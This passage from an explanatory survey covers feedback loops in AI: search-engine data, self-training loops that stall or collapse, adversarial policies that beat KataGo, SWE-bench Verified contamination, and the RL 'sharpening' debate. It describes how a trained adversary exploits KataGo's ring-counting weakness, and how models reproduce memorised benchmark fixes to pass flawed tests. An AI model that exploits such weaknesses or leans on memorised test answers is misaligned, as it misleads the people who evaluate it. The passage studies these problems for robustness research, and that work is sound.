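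The two main studies are consistent with each other. Bing already has plenty of data for most of its traffic, though more than 38.7% of its searches are for queries that users enter fewer than 100 times a year. Cliqz had much less data, so a larger share of its traffic was for queries where more data improves results quickly.

### Users respond only to what they see

The value of a larger dataset also depends on which responses it leaves out. When Tab shows nothing, Cursor gets no data on whether the user would have accepted a suggestion. If users would accept a certain kind of suggestion 40% of the time, there is still an 8% chance (0.6⁵) that they reject the first five. If the model then stops making such suggestions, no further data will correct its mistake, however many users the product has. This problem, in which a system's choices determine which responses it can learn from, is called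 exposure bias.

Search engines also get little evidence about the pages they rank low. According to Klein and colleagues, the first five results on Google typically receive about 80% of clicks, so a good page far down the list gets few clicks that could show its quality. In the Bing data, the click-through rate rose when the top result changed, which suggests that the new result was often more relevant. Before the change, Bing had only limited evidence of how users would respond to that result at the top.

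One remedy is to make some choices at random, record the probability of each choice, and use it to correct the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes this practice in live products. If a system shows an option one time in 50, each response to it can count 50 times, to make up for the 49 times it didn't appear. This can't help with options that never appear, and it makes estimates noisy when the probability is small, because a few responses carry very large weights. The problem is worst in rare situations. If an option appears in one of every 1,000 suitable situations, collecting 100 responses takes about 100,000 such situations, which might happen within minutes for a common type of edit and never for an unusual one.

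Users' messages also depend on what the system said before. Nie and colleagues tested how much this matters by training two copies of one model, which differed only in the conversations used for reinforcement learning. The copy trained on conversations with the latest deployed model had 10.6% greater depth and 1.6% greater breadth than the copy trained on conversations with earlier versions. Users had responded to the earlier models' habits, so their messages were less useful for correcting the current model's habits.

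Cliqz partly avoided the limits of its own results by using its browser and a browser extension to record searches and clicks on Google and Bing as well as on its own site. It could therefore learn about pages it would never have shown, but only if a competitor had shown them.

### Does a better product attract more users?

Allcott and colleagues tested this link in a field experiment with 2,354 desktop internet users in the United States. They paid some Google users $10 to switch to Bing for two weeks. For a randomly chosen part of this group, a browser extension reversed the order of Bing's ordinary search results. These people noticed that the results were worse, but Bing's later share among them was only 3.4 percentage points lower. The standard error was 2.9 points, so the true effect could be zero or as large as about 9 points.

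Using the product had a clearer effect. When the researchers asked Google users to choose a search engine, 1.2% switched to Bing. Among those who had accepted payment to use Bing for two weeks, 33% kept it. Many said it was better than they had expected.

The researchers then simulated the US desktop market, where Google's share was 88.9%. Making Bing the default in every browser reduced Google's share to 50.1%, while giving Bing all of Google's click data left Google's share at 88.9%. The full loop, in which a larger share brings more data and better results, added only about 1% to the effect of other changes. This corresponds to a g of about 0.01, far below the level at which growth would sustain itself. The effects were somewhat larger when the researchers assumed the strongest response to quality that their data allowed, but the conclusion was the same.

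Bing supplied the data for this study. Three of its five authors had worked at Microsoft Research, and another had been a litigation consultant for Google. The result also covers only desktop search, where many people keep their browser's default search engine. Professional programmers may compare their tools more carefully. Meta's tests show that a better-liked model can bring existing users back more often, but the tests don't measure how many new people it attracts.

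Klein and colleagues also describe a theoretical argument that the simulation leaves out, from a model by Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021) in which user data makes innovation cheaper. A smaller firm that invests in a better product can expect the leader to copy it at lower cost, so it may never invest. User data could then protect the leader even if each extra click improved its results very little.

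## Why do self-training loops stall or collapse?

Language models that train by checking their own answers don't have to wait for users, but they usually stop improving after a few rounds, and some lose what they had gained.

### A loop can gain only what its verifier can tell apart

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap as the improvement in a model's average score when a verifier filters or reweights its outputs:

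gap = J(filtered outputs) − J(all outputs)

J is the average score, such as the share of correct answers. The developers then train the model to produce outputs like the filtered ones. If it imitates them perfectly, its score rises by the size of the gap.

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If a model gets 40 answers out of 100 right, the verifier accepts 36 right answers and 18 wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is 36/54, or about 67%, which is a gap of about 27 points over the model's original 40%. If the model is already right 99% of the time, the share rises only to 0.891/0.894, or about 99.7%, so the gap is less than one point even though the error rate falls by about two-thirds. The true gain would probably be even smaller, because Song and colleagues expect the remaining mistakes of such an accurate model to be subtle and hard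 to detect.

Repeating the cycle can stop improving the model because training changes which mistakes it makes. If the verifier's acceptance rates stayed constant, accuracy would rise from 40% to 67%, 86%, 95% and then 98%. But suppose, as an extreme case, that the verifier always accepts certain kinds of wrong answer, which initially make up 30% of the model's mistakes, and always rejects the other kinds. After one round, the model makes only the mistakes that the verifier accepts, so filtering again removes none of them and accuracy stays at 67%.

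Real models seem closer to the extreme case. Song and colleagues ran the loop on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, using Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as quickly in large models as in small ones. When the 7-billion-parameter model judged answers without writing out its reasoning, the gap nearly vanished after one round.

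The size of the gap also depends on the task. For factual questions, it was below one point in Qwen-2 models of every size, although the largest answered 41% correctly. A model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise the right answer either. Checking a completed sudoku grid is much easier than filling one in, and the largest Qwen-2 model had a gap of 17 points on small puzzles, of which it solved 8.8%. The smaller models had almost no gap, so a task that is easy to check in principle may still be too hard for a particular model to check.

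### Poor judges of their own work

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) compares training on a model's own judgements with training on true labels. It uses Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver must work out who always tells the truth (knights) and who always lies (knaves). Each puzzle has one correct solution, and puzzles with more people are harder.

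Google's Gemma 3 models generated eight answers to each puzzle and judged each answer 16 times. The researchers discarded answers whose judgements were too evenly split, then trained each model to prefer the answers it had judged right over those it had judged wrong. In a variant called revision, the models also criticised their answers and tried to correct them.

| Model and training | Before training | Own judgements | True labels |
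|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 billion parameters, one stage | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% |
| 4 billion, one stage | 31.0% | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| 4 billion, one stage with revision | 31.0% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 4 billion, easy puzzles then harder ones | 31.0% | 44.8% | 53.3% |
| 12 billion, one stage with revision | 47.5% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The table gives the best result where the researchers tried several filter settings, which slightly favours the models' own judgements. Repeating the process on the same easy puzzles raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score to 40.7%, 43.3% and then 44.1%, so each round added less than the one before.

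The models' judgements explain much of the shortfall. Given 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, the 4-billion-parameter model accepted 26 of the right answers and 21 of the wrong ones. After one round of training it accepted 31 right and 9 wrong, so it had improved at judging answers as well as at solving problems. The 1-billion-parameter model initially accepted 16 right and 15 wrong. Its filter barely separated right answers from wrong ones, and training on its own judgements hardly improved it.

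Revision can also spoil correct answers. In a sample of 100 answers, one round of revision by the 4-billion-parameter model corrected 27 wrong answers and made 12 correct ones wrong. The smallest model spoiled nearly as many answers as it corrected.

With revision, the 12-billion-parameter model reached 98.5% of the performance of the model trained with true labels, according to Qi and colleagues, but most of that score was there before training. Training with its own judgements raised its score by 5.3 points, about 87% of the 6.1-point gain from true labels. This is still a strong result, and it suggests that more capable models may need fewer true labels.

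The gains were smaller on ordinary mathematics. After training on a broad set of problems, many without checkable answers, the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on the MATH500 test but fell from 89.2% to 89.0% on GSM8K. Doubling the self-generated data from 20,000 examples to 40,000 added little and slightly lowered two other scores. The researchers couldn't separate the effects of poor judgement and different training problems.

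### The same questions in new words

Some loops generate the questions as well as the answers. R-Zero, a 2025 method, starts with two copies of a language model. One copy, the Challenger, writes mathematics questions, and the other, the Solver, answers each question several times. If s is the share of answers that match the most common one, the Challenger earns

min(s, 1 − s)

This reward is highest when s = 0.5 and zero when all the answers agree, so it favours questions that the Solver finds difficult but not hopeless. The Solver then trains on these questions, treating its most common answer to each one as correct. If the Solver tends to repeat a mistake, training reinforces it.

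Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, ran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. The model's average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 42.6 before training to 49.1 at the third iteration, then lost nearly all of that gain, falling to 42.9 at the fifth.

The researchers attribute the fall to repetition. R-Zero penalises questions with similar wording, but it compares only questions in the same batch. The Challenger can therefore repeat questions from earlier iterations, or reuse their equations with different details, such as cars and wheels instead of chickens and rabbits. The share of questions that GPT-4o judged equivalent to earlier ones rose from 71% to 84%.

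R-Diverse instead compares the methods needed to solve the questions. A code-writing model turns each question into a short program with generic variable names, and the system compares the program with those for all stored earlier questions. The Challenger loses reward when the new program is too similar to an earlier one. Under this rule, the share of repeated questions fell from 59% to 53%, and the average mathematics score continued to rise for all five iterations, reaching 52.6.

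R-Diverse's questions also became harder. The untrained model correctly answered 47.5% of a sample from the first iteration and 39.0% of a sample from the fifth. This is evidence that the Challenger was not just rewording old problems.

R-Zero declined less on an 8-billion-parameter model. Its average fell to 53.1 by the fifth iteration, still above its starting score of 49.2, while R-Diverse reached 56.5. The R-Diverse team ran both methods and had an interest in the outcome, but another team later found a similar decline in R-Zero.

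Self-training can also make a model's answers less varied. As Song and colleagues repeated their loop, pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k. The models gave their usual answers more reliably but became less likely to find an unusual correct one among many attempts. The researchers suggest that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers, so the filter removed them.

### Collapse with a working verifier

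A reliable outside check doesn't prevent every failure. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on competitive programming problems, with a grader that ran the model's code and gave a reward of 1 or 0. The study's main training algorithm, REINFORCE, makes rewarded answers more probable. In one 200-step run, the success rate rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell almost to zero, even though the kind of problem and the reward stayed the same.

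The model lost the ability it was training on, rather than improving at one task by getting worse at others. Lin suggests that further training narrowed the model's behaviour to patterns that had earned rewards and overwrote its broader knowledge of programming. This is plausible, but the study has little direct evidence of damage to other abilities. One of its tests, which used programming problems in languages other than English, couldn't have detected a loss because every model scored close to zero.

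The 200-step run was also a single experiment. Lin obtained more typical results from 47 shorter runs of 20 steps each. Their average success rate peaked at 34.3% and ended at 16.6%, and none fell by more than 50 points. Linking ten such runs, each starting from the previous one's final model, gave an average final score of 11.8%, below the original model's score of about 25%.

Changing the training method helped only partly. With GRPO, which compares each answer with others to the same question, the linked runs ended at 20.7%. But each run still dropped an average of 16.5 points from its peak to its end, only slightly less than the 17.6 points with REINFORCE. Lin also tried penalising the model for moving away from a reference version of itself. In three linked 50-step runs, the unpenalised model ended at 6%, 75% and 22%, while the penalised versions never ended above 10%. Lin argues that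 the penalty kept the penalised versions close to models that had already deteriorated.

Such a collapse isn't inevitable. DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved over 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Lin's setup used only 50 training problems per run, which may have made it easier for the model to settle on a few narrow patterns. The study is evidence that a loop can fail despite a good verifier, but it is weaker evidence of how often this happens in large training runs.

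### Running out of new information

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, propose a measure that could warn developers before performance falls. They call it learnable information gain. After each round, they train a small language model, the proxy, on the questions and answers from that round. They then measure how hard the next round's text is for the proxy to predict. The cost of a text x with n tokens is

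ℓ(x) = −(1/n) × Σ log M(token | earlier tokens)

where M is the probability that the proxy gives each token. The gain in round t is

C_t = average cost of round t's text − average cost of round t − 1's text

Both averages use the proxy trained on round t − 1. If it gives every token of the old text a probability of 0.5, the old text's average loss is 0.69. If it gives every token of the new text a probability of 0.4, the new text's average loss is 0.92, and C_t is about 0.22. A positive value suggests the new round contains patterns missing from the previous one.

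If the proxy matched the previous round's distribution exactly, the measure would split into two parts:

C_t = KL(round t ‖ round t − 1) + H(round t) − H(round t − 1)

The KL divergence measures how different the new text is from the old, and the entropy H measures how varied each round's text is. These two parts of the measure can cancel out, for instance if a round covers new topics in more repetitive text, so a value near zero doesn't prove that two rounds contain the same material. The measure also doesn't account for correctness, so random nonsense would score highly because it is hard to predict.

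Despite these limits, C_t gave an early warning when the researchers ran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B for 15 rounds. It reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy on mathematics problems peaked at 43.0%. Accuracy then fell to 38.3% by round 8 and 28.9% by round 15. The average number of distinct correct solutions in eight attempts at each problem fell from 2.64 at the peak to 1.41 at the end.

The team found the same pattern of rise, plateau and decline in six self-training methods. The measure fell below its warning level one to four rounds before each peak. The paper's comparison includes R-Diverse, so greater variety probably delays the decline without preventing it.

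AlphaZero also trained on data it had produced itself, but the rules of the game and its search added information that the network lacked. R-Zero's majority vote only identifies the answer the Solver already gives most often. The problem is therefore a lack of new information. Self-generated data can supply that information if something independent scores it.

### The dispute over model collapse

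Model collapse is a decline over successive generations of models trained on data from earlier models. *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) studied what happens when generated data replaces real data.

Rare content is especially likely to be lost. If a phrase appears in one sentence out of 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 sentences has about a 37% chance of missing it. A model trained only on a sample without the phrase is unlikely to produce it, and so is the next model, which is trained only on the first model's output. Over many generations, the data becomes less varied.

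Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that collapse depends on discarding the real data. They found that developers can avoid it by keeping the original data and adding each generation's output to it.

A simple calculation shows why this makes such a difference. Suppose each model only has to estimate an average, and the random error from one dataset has a variance of 1. If each model learns only from its predecessor's output, every generation adds another full error. The variance is 10 after ten generations and 100 after a hundred. If each model learns from all the data so far, the newest dataset is only 1/n of the total in generation n, and its error adds only 1/n² to the variance. The total is then

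1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … < π²/6 ≈ 1.64

Error can stay bounded when each model trains on the original data plus the synthetic data from every earlier generation. If the nth generation adds 1/n² times as much error as the first, the total after ten generations is about 1.55 times the first generation's error, and it always stays below 1.65 times. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a limit of this form for linear regression, which fits straight-line relationships to data.

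The two results are compatible because they describe different ways of using data. Later papers sometimes miss this distinction. Song and colleagues, for example, cite the reply only as evidence that training on generated data causes deterioration, and omit its finding about accumulated data.

When data accumulates, the hundredth model in the calculation needs a hundred times as much data as the first, and its error is still larger, though the increase is bounded. Keeping real data can therefore prevent runaway deterioration, but it doesn't make each model better than the last. Improvement requires selecting the better outputs or adding new information.

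The dispute has recently shifted towards how much generated data to use and how to select it. According to Qi and colleagues, a 2025 study by Kang and colleagues found that generated data often stops helping, or starts to do harm, once it exceeds a critical share of the training mixture. Including some real data may therefore not be enough.

Selection doesn't guarantee success either. R-Zero filtered its questions by difficulty and still lost variety, and Lin's model deteriorated despite a working grader. Calling all these declines "model collapse" would hide that they have different causes and need different remedies.

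### What keeps a loop going

Several of these studies changed one part of a loop and measured the effect, which is better evidence for a remedy than an observed decline alone.

| Change to the loop | Study | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| True labels for the second, harder stage | Qi and colleagues | 44.8% | 53.3% |
| Problems from outside the loop | Wang and colleagues | 53.6% | 55.7% |
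| Memory of earlier questions | Li and colleagues | 49.6% | 52.6% |
| Stopping runs soon after the expected peak | Lin | 11.8% | 22.2% |

The scores come from different tests, so only the two figures in each row can be compared.

An outside check produced a large gain on the logic puzzles, and its timing mattered. When the 4-billion-parameter model used its own judgements for the easy puzzles and true labels for the harder ones, it scored 53.3%, the same as with true labels throughout. With true labels only for the easy puzzles, it reached at most 48.0%. If this holds for other tasks, developers with few labels should save them for problems the model can't yet judge.

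Combining several imperfect checks can also help. Song and colleagues had the largest Qwen-2 model check its mathematics answers in three ways, and kept only the answers that passed all three. The gap rose to 3.65 points, compared with 2.51 for the best single check. Combining checks helps the model use what it already knows, but it can't supply facts the model lacks.

Fresh problems help most when they address a model's weaknesses. Wang and colleagues trained one proxy on problems the model had answered correctly and another on problems it had answered wrongly. They then added outside problems that looked more like the failures than the successes. This worked better than choosing problems at random or by difficulty alone, however many they added.

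The R-Diverse experiments provide the clearest evidence for variety. Removing both the penalty for resembling earlier questions and the reuse of those questions in training lowered the average from 52.6 to 49.6, while removing only the reuse lowered it to 51.2. Li and colleagues think reuse stops the Solver from forgetting old skills as new kinds of question arrive. The reused questions were also generated, so these experiments don't test the value of real data. The evidence for keeping real data comes from Gerstgrasser and colleagues.

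Developers can also limit the damage by saving earlier versions of the model. Lin restarted training from different points in the 200-step run. The model reached 81% after 20 more steps when restarted from step 50, near the peak, but ended at zero when restarted from step 150, after the collapse.

For the linked runs, Lin used a rule that set the length of each run based on when the previous one had peaked, and passed on the model from that peak. This raised the final REINFORCE score from 11.8% to 22.2%, though the second figure comes from only three chains and is still below the original model's 25%. Combining the rule with GRPO improved two of three chains. The third was still at about 33% after nine runs, then fell to zero in the tenth.

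## Is a superhuman system strong throughout its own domain?

Even when a feedback loop keeps working, the program's rating is only an average over the games it happened to play. If situation s comes up with frequency f(s), and the program's expected score in it is r(s), then

average score = Σ f(s) × r(s)

The worst-case score is the lowest r(s) that an opponent can bring about, and it can be far below the average. Suppose a program scores 0.9 against a rival in ordinary games but always loses from one position that arises once in 1,000 games. Its average score falls to about 0.899, and its Elo lead from 382 points to 380. Nobody would notice the weakness from the rating, but an opponent who could set up the position at will would win every game.

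### Checking moves against a perfect solver

Connect Four is small enough for a solver to find the best move in any position. For *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026), Kong, Ram and Yu trained programs with AlphaZero's method and compared their moves with the solver's. In 60 games that the programs played against themselves, 78.5% of the moves were optimal, and every game contained at least one mistake. In 56 positions reached by random moves, only 58.9% of the programs' moves were optimal. The solver prefers faster wins, so even a slower winning move probably counts as a mistake. The method can also do better than these figures, since Neumann and Gros trained Connect Four networks that came within 10 Elo points of perfect play.

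The same study included Chomp, in which players take turns removing squares from a rectangular board and try to avoid the poisoned corner. Ordinary self-play did badly on a 10×11 board, so the researchers added the solver's answers to the training data. The new programs then made no mistakes in 60 games against themselves, but they hadn't mastered Chomp, because they chose wrongly in 6 of 35 positions reached by random moves.

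### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

Nobody can solve full-sized Go, but researchers can look for weaknesses in a program by training an opponent to find them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) did this to KataGo, the open-source program that learned mainly through self-play. Their adversary started with random parameters and played against frozen copies of KataGo, beginning with early, weak versions. It trained only on its own moves, and when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

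One adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. KataGo, playing without search, would pass while the adversary was ahead on points. The adversary won 99.9% of its games after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

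The researchers trained another adversary against the repaired version, and it found a deeper weakness. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the standard KataGo running 4,096 search simulations per move, a setting they estimate is much stronger than the best human players. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. More search helped KataGo only partly. The adversary still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo ran a million simulations per move, and 72% of 50 games at ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

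The adversary's 97.3% score against KataGo corresponds to an Elo lead of about 620 points, but the adversary loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats easily. No set of Elo ratings can describe these results, because ratings place all players in a single order.

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo usually rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the whole ring.

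Other Go programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Even these low rates are higher than expected for a program that loses to amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the adversary's method by studying its games and then won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost never let a human professional lose. Other players have since beaten several leading programs in the same way.

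### Why self-play missed the weakness

David Wu, KataGo's creator, proposed an explanation in the discussion of *Go has been un-solved*, a post about the attack. KataGo's network was convolutional, which means each layer passes information only between neighbouring points on the board. Wu suggests that the network counts liberties by passing running totals along a chain of stones. In a ring, a total can travel round and be added again, so the network might count ten liberties for a group that has five. In his tests, KataGo's misjudgement disappeared when he edited the position to break the ring, even if the inner group stayed surrounded.

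Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so a network gains little from learning to count them correctly. Self-play can also keep such positions rare. If both sides wrongly evaluate a ring as safe, neither has a reason to attack it, so no game result corrects the error. A product has a similar exposure bias if it learns only from the suggestions it shows.

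A change to KataGo's training supports this part of the explanation. Its developers began starting a few tenths of a percent of training games from positions that already contained rings, and Wu reports that the network's judgements of many such positions changed dramatically within two months. According to *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026), KataGo's original design already included starting games from random moves or slightly altered past positions. That variety wasn't enough on its own; changes of this kind mostly produce positions close to ordinary play.

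Network design also seems to matter. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares two networks trained on the same million human games, one convolutional and one that also had transformer layers, which can connect distant points directly. Starting from positions with a ring already on the board, Wang's adversary beat the convolutional network in 70.4% of games and the mixed network in 23.9%. Neither network had learned from self-play, so self-play can't be the only cause of the weakness, and large rings are rare in human games too.

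### Three defences

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to remove the weakness. The first was the training that KataGo's developers had already begun, with games that start from ring positions. For the second, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the new KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. For the third, they built a Go program that uses a transformer instead of a convolutional network, and trained it through self-play until it was about as strong as top professionals.

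The first two defences worked well against adversaries that KataGo had already met. The researchers then trained new adversaries, usually starting from an old one, and these again won by capturing rings:

| Defended program | Simulations per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
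| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The new attacks used rings of different sizes and shapes, or different groups inside them. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, but KataGo's defence against one often failed against the next. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the study, KataGo's developer explains that the number of possible ring positions is enormous and that the network doesn't carry over enough of what it knows from ordinary fights. One new adversary didn't use rings. It induced KataGo to give away two stones where a rule against repeating earlier positions prevented KataGo from recapturing. This worked in 91% of games at 512 simulations per move, but less well with more search.

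The defences did make attacks harder. One adversary, trained against the final arms-race version with less than 5% of that version's computing power, won 81% of games at 512 simulations per move but only 4% at 4,096. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports a similar decline in win rate for the adversary that beat the December 2023 version, from 65% at 4,096 simulations to 27% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing power, and think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. The obstacle is finding those attacks, which took 18 times as much computing power as the defence in their arms race.

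KataGo's developers released stronger and more efficient transformer networks in July 2026 and began using them for self-play in August, according to the project's training site. The site rates networks only against other KataGo networks, so its ratings don't show whether the new ones resist the ring attack. The earlier transformer program's 78% loss rate is a reason not to assume they do.

### When average strength is enough

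Some readers thought these results were oversold. One commenter on *Go has been un-solved* called its title misleading because the people who beat KataGo used a strategy that took a large training run to find. Another replied that players win by knowing things their opponents don't, and that the match score is the same wherever that knowledge came from.

How much these weaknesses matter depends on how the system is used. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before their work. A mistake in one position in a thousand hardly matters to someone reviewing an ordinary game, but it matters much more if somebody can profit from causing it, as in automated financial trading. Failures can also occur without an adversary. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes a Go problem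 that modern programs all failed, although nobody had designed it to defeat them.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Pim Niemeijer found no reliable way to beat the Stratego program Ataraxos, but one person playing 20 games can explore far less than an adversarial program can during training.

### New levels of the same game

A system can also fail in new situations that nobody chose for their difficulty. Until the late 2010s, researchers commonly tested game-playing agents on the same levels used for training, which could reward memorisation. Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI used separate levels for training and testing in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They built CoinRun, a platform game that generates its own levels, and trained agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. Agents trained on few levels did much better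 on those than on new ones. The gap shrank as the researchers added training levels, but was still noticeable at 16,000.

The team extended the experiment to a set of 16 games called Procgen in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Agents trained on small sets of levels again did poorly on new ones, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. Starpilot, the spaceship shooter that Zheng and colleagues used to study scaling, is one of these games.

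Training on more levels helps by covering the game more densely, but the training and test levels come from the same generator. An agent that does equally well on both has learned to play the levels the generator tends to produce, and could still fail on a level that a person designed to be unusual. KataGo had a similar problem, despite training on tens of millions of different games.

### A programming test with known answers

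A fixed test raises the same doubt about language models, because a high score may reflect familiarity with its particular questions. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. In each problem, a model receives a description of a fault and must change the code to fix it. The fix counts as correct only if it passes every test in a set that the model can't see. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers remove faulty problems from an older collection, and developers widely used it to report progress.

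OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 (59.4%). In 49 of those 82, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a particular function name that the description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose the audited ones for their difficulty for o3.

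These flaws make models look worse than they are. If all 82 problems were impossible and the rest were sound, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best reported score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the leading models were close to that level.

Prior exposure to the answers has the opposite effect. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems for up to 15 turns each. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. In one case, Gemini supplied such details when given only the problem's identification code. GPT-5 had seen the official fixes, so another model checked that its questions didn't give too much away.

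Memory can also help a model pass a flawed test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning mentioned an option from a later release of the software. The hidden tests required that option, but the problem description didn't. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, slightly more than the six-point rise in the best score. OpenAI gives examples of contamination but doesn't estimate how many points it adds, so it's unclear whether memory caused the whole rise.

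The audit therefore casts much more doubt on claims based on small differences near the top of the scale than on the large early gains, which OpenAI still regards as a strong sign of progress. OpenAI has stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, and Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test independently, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. A better benchmark would use private problems, so that models couldn't have trained on the answers, and tests that accept any correct solution.

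## Does reinforcement learning teach new abilities or make existing ones reliable?

Even on a sound test with private questions, a model may score higher either because it has learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before or because it now reliably solves problems it used to solve only occasionally. Researchers disagree about how much of each happens when language models train on automatically checked answers (RLVR).

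The dispute turns on pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k is the average of this chance over all the problems in a test, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

Suppose a test has two problems, A and B. The base model solves A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.02. After training, the model solves A with probability 0.95 and never solves B.

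| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.475 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The trained model is better when someone wants a single answer. But the base model overtakes it at four attempts, because it can still solve problem B. If reinforcement learning taught many new abilities, the trained model should stay ahead over many attempts by solving problems the base model keeps missing.

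### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison for Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. The trained versions had learned from two collections of mathematics problems through GRPO. On six mathematics tests, they did better than the base models with few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them when the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva test, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The pattern was the same on programming tests and on mathematics problems with pictures.

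In one of the team's own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a position paper, calls such results "sharpening", meaning that training steers a model towards good answers it could already produce.

Yue and colleagues also measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's answers. It was about as high as the probability of the base model's own most likely answers. This supports the sharpening view, but the test covered only two problems, with 16 answers from each model.

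By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate written solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 stayed well ahead of its base model as k grew. Those solutions came from outside the model, whereas reinforcement learning used only the model's own attempts.

### Right answers by luck

With enough attempts, a model can reach a right answer through wrong reasoning. Random guessing on an AIME question, which has 1,000 possible answers, would have about a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. The base models' success at large k might therefore be partly luck.

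Yue and colleagues checked by hand whether models reached correct answers through valid reasoning. On GSM8K school mathematics problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time, the base model had done so at least once on 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model on 23 of 25. On hard AIME problems, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The base models also caught up with the trained models in programming, where a wrong solution is very unlikely to pass every test by chance.

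Luck therefore probably doesn't explain most of the result, though the AIME check covered very few problems. Cheng and colleagues cite later work by Wen and colleagues showing that the comparison can change when researchers score the reasoning as well as the final answer.

### Longer training

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would let a model surpass its base. In 2025, Liu and colleagues designed ProRL to keep a model exploring during long training runs. They reported that it expanded the range of problems the model could solve. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

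In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested ProRL's models with up to 16,384 attempts per problem. Four of them had also worked on ProRL. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, the trained model solved 96% on the first attempt and the base model 12%, but both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On a task called leg counting, the trained model solved 28% with one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model solved 40% and the trained model 30%. On three other tasks, including a planning puzzle called BoxNet, the trained model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts.

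Of 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that the base model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the base model did. All but nine of the gains were outside mathematics. Other trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters gained and lost fewer questions, but each lost more than it gained.

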